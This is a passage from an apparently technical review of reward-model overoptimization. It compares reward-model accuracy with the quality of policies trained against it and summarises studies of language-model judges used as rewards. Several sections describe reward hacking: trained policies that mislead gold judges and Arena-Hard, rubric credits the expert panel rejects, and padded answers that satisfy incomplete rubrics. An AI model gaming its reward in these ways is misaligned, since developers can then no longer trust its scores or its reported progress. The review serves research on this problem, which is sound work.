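The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. Each method has its own pair of coefficients. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best stopping points, $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

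For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, true reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, and falls to 1.16 at 60,000 samples. The decline is slow because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimize against them for longer. The researchers attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, and link regressional Goodhart to the gap between the predicted reward and the initial rise in true reward. A test on ordinary answers probably reveals more about that initial rise than about $\beta$, which depends on answers that appear only after heavy optimization.

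Still, held-out performance was informative in this setting. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their hypothesis that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not.

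KL distance from the initial policy is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, but reached a higher peak in true reward. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. A larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

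The pattern also holds for DPO and similar algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the formula from reinforcement learning fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

A developer can also collect fresh labels during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final true reward if the coefficients stay the same and the distances are additive. They did not test this, and fresh labels from the same AI judge would repeat its systematic errors.

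### What more labels can buy

The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and in their model the labels carry no information about any others. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ answers lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, so even a perfect learner can't gain more than that. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

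$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The developer should therefore let $K$ grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. A smaller limit wastes data, and a larger one invites overoptimization.

To test the rule, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They used these smaller models to select among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. On the fitted curve, going from 6,000 labels to 60,000 adds about seven-eighths as much reward as going from 600 to 6,000.

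The pattern held with noisy labels. In one version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold standard's clean labels, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ still explained about 95% of the variation. This supports the theory that random errors slow learning without changing its direction. The errors were relatively mild for their number, since most fell on pairs with similar scores.

Aouad and colleagues used the gold standard to find each peak. A developer with only an imperfect reward model would not know where to stop optimizing, and so might gain less. The researchers also reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train any policies.

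### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues tested accuracy itself as a predictor. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. Every reward model then served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which made 90 pairings of a truth with an imperfect copy. For each pairing they measured accuracy on RewardBench and compared two policies, one optimized against the copy ($\pi$) and one against the truth ($\pi^*$):

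$$\text{score} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A score of 1 means that training on the copy increased the average true reward as much as training on the true reward did, and 0 means that it produced no increase.

Accuracy had a rank correlation with this score of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different scores. A developer who always picked the most accurate of the nine copies would get policies with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the policy's rank) of 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO. Always getting the best policy would give 1, always getting the second best would give 0.5, and picking at random would average 0.31.

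Accuracy alone can't explain the results. Two reward models agree on the same share of pairs whichever one is treated as the truth, but swapping their roles changed the scores. When the reward model trained on clean labels was treated as the truth, optimizing against the others hardly ever lowered true reward. When one trained with 15% of its labels flipped was treated as the truth, optimizing against nearly all the others eventually lowered it.

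The quality of the answers in the test pairs also affected prediction, but sampling them from the policy that would be optimized did not consistently improve it. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good answer and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO improves the policy's answers more than best-of-n does, so a reward model's mistakes among good answers do more harm. Agreement rates measured on pairs with one obviously bad answer would not reflect those mistakes.

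Prediction was also less subject-specific under PPO. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of at most 0.34 with it. Under PPO, the correlation for accuracy on mathematics prompts was 0.15, lower than for any other category, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others.

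Collecting several answers to each prompt, rather than a single pair, improved prediction slightly. The correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. Five answers form ten pairs, so a test can check whether the reward model orders the whole set correctly, which is closer to what optimization requires. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. With a fixed number of noisy comparisons, the advantage shrank quickly under best-of-n and was insignificant under PPO.

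These correlations are uncertain. Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty in another set of PPO runs and got rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.67. The 0.48 came from runs with no penalty, the same setting that had given 0.61 in the main experiment.

A larger problem is that random flips represent only one kind of error. They make the ten reward models differ only in how noisy they are, which accuracy measures well. Real judges also differ in the kind of mistakes they make, and the experiment included nothing like a judge that consistently rewards flattery or invented quotations. When the researchers instead varied how much data each reward model was trained on, accuracy predicted the trained model's quality much less well than when they varied model size, possibly because the accuracies were so close together. The correlation of 0.75 therefore may not hold for a choice between AI judges.

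### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained T5 models, small language models from Google, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved reward models at many stages of training, with accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness, and used them to train the T5 models with PPO. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

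Three other reward models provided an indirect measure of the policies' quality. Their accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than those of the best reward models under test. A policy could therefore improve by human standards and still receive a lower score, or get worse and receive a higher one.

Picking the single best run also favours reward models of middling accuracy. If accuracy made no difference among ten reward models, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in ten. Convincing evidence that policy quality declines at the highest accuracies would require averaging several runs at each level of accuracy.

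A reward model saved after two training steps differs from one saved after a thousand in the size and spread of its scores as well as in accuracy, and reward variance can affect learning speed independently of accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the most successful reward models gave higher and more varied rewards for relevance, higher but less varied ones for factuality, and lower but more varied ones for completeness. They also stopped training whenever the policy's KL divergence passed a threshold, so training with a reward model that gave larger scores could have stopped sooner.

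They attribute the result to overfitting by the most accurate reward models. But they measured accuracy on test data, where ordinary overfitting would lower it. A reward model could still judge the dataset's answers well and the policy's answers badly. That would be an example of the mismatch between test pairs and policy answers, and it wouldn't mean that moderate accuracy is itself an advantage. The experiment supports the conclusion that the most accurate reward model need not train the best policy, but it is weak evidence that developers should prefer a less accurate one.

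### Policies rated by human voters

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy on human preferences leads to policies that people like, which experiments with a gold standard can't show. They sampled 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with nine public reward models. For each reward model, they paired its top-ranked answer to a prompt, as the preferred answer, with a lower-ranked one, as the rejected answer, and trained a policy on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed Arena, then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies without knowing which was which.

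The researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes between other models' answers:

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |
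| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. On the usual Arena scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy.

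Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor among the metrics that Frick and colleagues tried. The two columns of the table have a correlation of 0.71, but this drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which share a developer. With only nine policies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also tried many combinations of metrics and subjects, so some high correlations would appear by chance.

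Their most useful suggestion may be to check a reward model's accuracy on its worst type of prompt. When they divided the votes by type of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and instruction following, accuracy in the weakest categories predicted Arena scores better than average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This is probably because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, which an average would hide.

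A rule that always prefers the longer answer matched 59.8% of the human votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models matched. It matched only 6% of the votes in which the shorter answer had won. Frick and colleagues did not train a policy with this rule, but optimizing for length alone would produce a poor one. A rule can therefore agree with nearly 60% of human votes without using the content of the answers.

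AlpacaFarm's noisy labels were good for ranking and poor for training, and the same can be true of a reward model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models from the earlier votes almost as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it did not improve. Mistakes on individual pairs can cancel out when a ranking averages over many pairs, but in DPO each mistake becomes a training label. Across the nine reward models, accuracy at ranking models had almost no correlation with the Arena scores.

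Frick and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' Arena scores. Wen and colleagues had found a positive relationship using the same benchmark's data, but their reward models ranged from good to badly corrupted, and nobody had tuned them to do well on the benchmark. Frick and colleagues selected popular models that already scored highly on it. Developers who use a benchmark to choose their designs can raise the score without improving the reward model, so the benchmark itself becomes subject to Goodhart's law.

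### Best-of-n and PPO in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built mostly from unpublished prompts that people had written to chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks also correlated less strongly for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself. The researchers see this as a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to the first version.

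*RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' average results across these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark bring larger gains in code and mathematics when used to choose the best of several answers.

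PPO gave a very different picture. The team trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tülu models | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tülu, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
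| 2 built on Tülu, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO results are averages over different sets of tests, so they can be compared only within a column.

Accuracy distinguished the bad reward models from the decent ones. A reward model that scored 6.1, far below chance, made the policy much worse, and one close to chance left the policy's quality unchanged. Among the nine decent reward models in the first row, accuracy made no visible difference. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Similarly, in the Google study, the more accurate of two AI-labelled reward models trained the policy that people liked less.

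The three reward models built on Llama had the highest accuracy and the best best-of-16 results, but the policies trained against them with PPO barely improved. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should be built on the same model as the policy. The poor PPO results persisted with a different KL penalty, and four other measures of accuracy didn't predict them either. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly prefer text from the model they were built on, though they don't show that this preference caused the poor results. The results for the two Skywork reward models suggest a second kind of mismatch, between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO.

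Three reward models with a common ancestor are limited evidence for a general rule, and the human votes are a partial counterexample. In those votes, the Llama policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from an unrelated family, did better than the one trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The results may differ because PPO keeps using the reward model as the policy changes and DPO does not. If the rule does hold for PPO, it limits the choice of reward model more than the choice of judge, because a developer can use labels from any judge to train a reward model descended from the policy, as Lee and colleagues did.

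The flat results in the first row may also understate how much accuracy matters. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues trained with various settings and reported only the checkpoint that scored best on the final tests. This can hide overoptimization, because it discards checkpoints from after scores began to fall. The tests also come from the Tülu 3 suite, which mostly measures knowledge and reasoning. Frick and colleagues instead measured what voters preferred, and in their results accuracy seemed to matter even between 57% and 67%.

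Wen et al. and Malik et al. both found that reward-model accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of PPO. Best-of-n selects among answers written by the starting policy, so the reward model scores text similar to its test data, and only the order of the scores matters.

### Proposed replacements for accuracy

Most proposals still compare answers but change what counts as a good result. Malik and colleagues include questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. This tests the size of score differences, which ordinary accuracy ignores. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would push the policy towards "red" for no reason. Scores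 on these questions correlated relatively weakly with best-of-n results, but none of the tests used in that comparison measured this skill.

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, calibration was a poor substitute for accuracy as a predictor of the outcome. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with the outcome under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO.

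Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose testing a reward model on whole policies. Their method needs only examples of preferred and rejected behaviour, and it assumes that an expert produced the preferred examples and a worse policy produced the rejected ones. It uses the expert's examples to estimate how valuable each action is in each situation. It then starts with a policy that imitates the rejected behaviour and improves it step by step, making actions with higher estimated value more likely. In theory, each policy in the series is better than the one before.

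The reward model under test then scores behaviour sampled from each policy in the series. Its grade is the average rank correlation between its ordering and the known one,

$$\text{PPAC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho\big(R_i,\,R^*\big)$$

where $R^*$ is the known order of the policies, $R_i$ the order implied by the reward model from starting situation $i$, and $\rho$ Spearman's rank correlation. A reward model that recognizes every improvement gets 1, and one that reverses the order gets −1. The test covers policies of widely different quality without running reinforcement learning on the reward model.

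Wang and colleagues report that this measure reflects reward quality better than existing ones in grid-world navigation and continuous control, but they did not test it on language models. The assumption about experts would often fail for language models, since both answers in a preference pair may come from the same policy, and the better one can still be mediocre. Like accuracy, the measure also depends only on order, so it would not detect the problem with a reward model that ranks policies correctly but barely separates their answers.

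## Language-model judges used directly as the reward

In most of the experiments so far, the judge's labels trained a reward model. Developers can instead have the judge score every answer during the policy's training, as Lee and colleagues did in direct-RLAIF. The policy can then exploit the judge's own errors throughout training. Several studies from 2026 measured both how well such judges agreed with a standard and how good the resulting policies were.

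### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary judges with reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before giving a score. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold standard and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

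The ordinary judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score (distillation). They then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of $1 - (\hat s - s)^2/81$ for predicting $\hat s$ when the gold score was $s$. Reinforcement learning mainly taught them to finish their output properly, which cut malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%.

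Each judge then trained three policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, here eight, and computes an advantage for each:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Throughout training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

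The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge by Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two scores picked at random from the whole pool. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

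Alpha counts some errors that have no effect on training. Suppose the gold scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. A judge that scores every answer one point too high has an alpha of 0.92, but GRPO subtracts the group's average, so training would produce the same policy as with the gold scores. A judge that is perfect except for giving one answer in 200 a 9 instead of a 0 has a higher alpha, about 0.97, but a policy trained with it could learn to write only worthless answers.

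A real judge showed a small difference of this kind in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), where three people and the judge rated 150 answers for harmfulness. The judge's ranking of the answers agreed with people's about as well as people's rankings agreed with each other (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82). Its alpha was slightly lower than theirs (0.79 and 0.81), probably because it rated some kinds of answer as less harmful on average.

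The results of Liu and colleagues' experiment, with alpha multiplied by 100, were:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar failure |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Similar failure |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Worst of the three effort levels |
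| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Three of these judges had an agreement of about 86, but their policies' results differed widely. The 4B judge had lower agreement than either 14B judge, yet its policies' gold scores kept rising while those of the 14B judges' policies collapsed. Most of the policies trained with ordinary judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. With larger ordinary judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Adding a KL penalty to the runs with the 14B judge did not help at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

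Rubrics, in this case lists of requirements that the gold judge wrote for each prompt, raised the agreement of an untrained 14B judge from 41.7 to 60.9 and that of the trained one by about two points. The policies trained with these judges were still poor.

The effort levels refer to how long the gold judge reasoned when it produced the training examples. The distilled judges wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Longer reasoning went with higher agreement and better gold scores. But reasoning alone was not enough. The 8B judge trained only by reinforcement learning, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, failed in the same way as the ordinary judges. Policies trained by a distilled 1.7B judge also failed this way, though less severely.

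Liu and colleagues also trained 8B judges to compare two answers instead of scoring one. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The reasoning judge matched the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs and the ordinary judge on 90.0%. Here the more accurate judge also produced the policy with the higher gold score, and the policy trained with the ordinary judge again collapsed. Training took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

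### When the stronger judge is wrong

The successful Llama policy earned its high scores with answers that misled the gold judge. Its answers also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, and the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing. That score put the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%.

The ordinary judges may have had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share, so the gold judge's scores fell when policies exploited them. The distilled judges had learned to reason like the gold judge and probably picked up its weaknesses too, so its scores rose when policies exploited those. If so, policies trained with either kind of judge went wrong, but the gold judge's scores revealed the failure only in those trained with ordinary judges. High agreement can therefore make a failure harder to detect if the judge being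 tested and the standard make the same mistakes.

Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which the researchers take as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. A developer watching only the scores would have taken the faster rise for a breakthrough. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the policies' answers, and several revisions of the gold judge's instructions did not fix it.

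Developers usually check a stronger judge model on ordinary answers, which is weak evidence of how well it will score answers from a policy trained against it for a thousand steps. The weaker model being trained can produce a high-scoring answer by chance, and training then makes similar answers more common, even if the model cannot identify why the answer scored well.

Adding a second judge helps only if its errors are different. Arena-Hard used a different judge, different prompts and comparisons instead of scores, and the policy still did well. But OpenAI made both judges, and the work on preference leakage found that related models can share preferences, so the experiment does not show whether a judge from another company would have been misled. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder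 prompts, although the one trained with the judge that compared responses reached 86.2%.

Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their study can't show whether reasoning judges trained better policies early in training, before scores rose sharply.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends using a stronger judge. It tracks two scores during training, one from the judge that provides the reward and one from a stronger judge of a different model family. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores by a constant, which cannot make one curve rise while the other falls. Diverging curves would therefore be evidence of a real problem, even though the stronger judge is not always right.

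This holds only for a bias that affects all answers equally. If the stronger judge dislikes long answers more than people do, and training makes answers longer, the judge's curve will fall even if people are just as satisfied. Diverging curves are still a useful warning, but Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that two curves can rise together while a policy goes wrong, so curves that stay together are weak evidence of quality.

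### The opposite result for reasoning judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment on creative writing and found that judges without reasoning usually trained better policies. Their gold judge, a 32B Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit, was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, used those judges to compare pairs of new answers from a policy, and trained the policy on the comparisons with DPO.

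Reasoning judges were more accurate than judges without reasoning at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge without reasoning reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of comparisons, so repeating the training might give different gaps.

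Higher accuracy also did not always mean a better policy when comparing versions of the same judge. The accuracy of a 4B reasoning judge rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version did.

Two similarities help reconcile the studies. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning without distillation, like the reasoning judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' study. In both studies, the winning judges also resembled the gold judge they were measured against. Liu and colleagues' winning judges had copied the gold judge's reasoning, while those in the creative-writing experiment answered immediately, as their gold judge did. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a judge might do well by sharing the gold judge's biases, but they did not test this.

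Their outside check was inconclusive. A larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the story from the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge 42 times. In one setting, 94% of the stories from that kind of policy began with the same line. People who read several stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that sees one prompt at a time cannot, and an agreement rate measured on separate pairs does not capture it.

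In both studies, larger judges generally trained better policies by the gold judge's standard, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters did best with a 14B judge that didn't use reasoning. Many policies in both studies also got worse after their peak. By the end, those trained by reasoning judges had lost 130 Elo points on average, compared with 60 for those trained by the other judges.

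### Ties between rewards

Even an accurate judge can be a poor source of rewards if it gives too many answers the same score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The judge checked the answer against each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

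In one format the judge called each criterion true or false, and in the other it rated each criterion from 0 to 10. With five equally weighted criteria, ratings allow 51 possible rewards, while true/false verdicts allow only six, so some of the eight answers in a GRPO group must tie.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of the eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The six tied answers account for 15 of the 28 possible pairs, a tie rate of 54%. The advantage is about +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the answer with 0.6 and −2.56 for the worst answer. Training therefore strongly discourages the worst answer but can't favour the best of the six, even if it is much better than the others. If all eight tied, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. A complete tie is the extreme case of low reward variance, which can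 slow training even when a reward model ranks answers perfectly.

The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results on two tests in each field, giving 16 comparisons between the two formats. Ratings produced fewer ties in every training setting, and the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge they did better in seven of eight:

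| Policy and test, with GPT-OSS-20B as judge | True/false | Rating from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HealthBench | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.164 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RaR-Medicine | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.285 ± 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ResearchQA | 0.383 ± 0.005 | 0.402 ± 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RaR-Science | 0.334 ± 0.006 | 0.349 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HealthBench | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.269 ± 0.003 |
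| Qwen3-1.7B, RaR-Medicine | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.326 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ResearchQA | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.589 ± 0.014 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RaR-Science | 0.522 ± 0.007 | 0.520 ± 0.011 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated runs. Only three of the eight differences are larger than both standard deviations, and the average difference is about 0.01. Of all 16 differences, five are that large, four in favour of ratings and one against. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23% of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence. The result for the stronger judge is more convincing, though its eight comparisons come from only four pairs of training setups, each tested twice.

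Meanwhile, the stronger judge's measured accuracy fell in all four of its settings when it switched to ratings. The two accuracy figures measure different things, so this is not a clear case of lower accuracy and better policies. For true/false verdicts, accuracy is the share that match the majority of three stronger models. For ratings, it is one minus the average distance from those models' mean rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge gives a 7 and the stronger models average 9, the judge scores 0.8. If they all gave true/false verdicts instead, the same opinions might all become "true", and the judge would score 1. Some of the fall may therefore come from small disagreements that ratings count and true/false verdicts hide.

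Tie rates don't fully explain policy quality either. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's true/false verdicts served as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on medicine. Dropping the written explanation before each verdict raised the tie rate from 35% to 69% early in training. In 39% of groups, all eight answers received the same reward. The resulting policy still scored 0.262 on HealthBench and 0.323 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 for the policy whose judge explained each verdict first. Losing the signal from more than a third of the groups may do little harm if the rest contain enough to learn from.

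Judges that gave their verdict before explaining it trained the best policy in 12 of 16 cases and had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The weaker judge benefited most from this order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

### Judging several criteria at once

Checking each criterion in a separate call to the judge is expensive. Batching, or asking the judge to assess the whole rubric in one call, is cheaper, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it mostly made both the judgments and the policies worse. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the judge repeated its verdicts less reliably in seven. Groups in which all answers had the same reward became more common in all eight.

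Batching produced the better policy in six of 16 comparisons. The difference was larger than both standard deviations in seven of the 16, and batching did worse in all seven. With the weaker judge, for example, batching lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on RaR-Medicine from 0.266 to 0.239, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.005. The evidence against batching is therefore stronger than the evidence for ratings.

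Batching also changed the direction of the weaker judge's errors. The judge called more criteria true at every position in the rubric, especially in the early and middle positions. A policy could exploit this by meeting the criteria near the end and neglecting the others, though the study does not report whether any policy did. Batching affected the stronger judge much less.

These results may depend on the size of the policy. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ratings did better on three of four tests, but batching did better on two and worse on the other two. They report only the best checkpoint for each of these policies, with no repeated runs, and most of the differences are 0.01 or less.

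Zhang and colleagues also used judges for best-of-n selection without any training. The chosen answer beat a single sample in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 points with 40. These gains are compatible with the failures under reinforcement learning, because selecting from 40 answers optimizes against the judge far less than training for many steps does.

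### A better judge and an incomplete rubric

Large differences in agreement do seem to matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 7B policy on medicine and science rubrics with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. It checked both judges against a panel of three models from different companies to limit dependence on any single model: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

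| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Reached 0.316, still rising |

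A new credit is a criterion that the judge starts to count as met during training. With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent progress eventually consisted of new credits that no panel member accepted. By the end of training, this policy had lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench. The agreement rates, measured on the starting policy's answers, were higher for the better judge but were a poor guide to how far the weak judge's verdicts would deteriorate.

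The policy trained with the strong judge had a different problem. Strong models preferred its answers to the untrained policy's when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so a longer answer with more claims could meet more criteria and still be worse overall. A judge can therefore agree with experts on every rubric item and still reward the wrong answer if the rubric leaves something out.

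The panel is an imperfect standard, but Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with human graders in medicine and science. The members' macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights both kinds of verdict equally, was between 79 and 81, similar to published figures for agreement between people.

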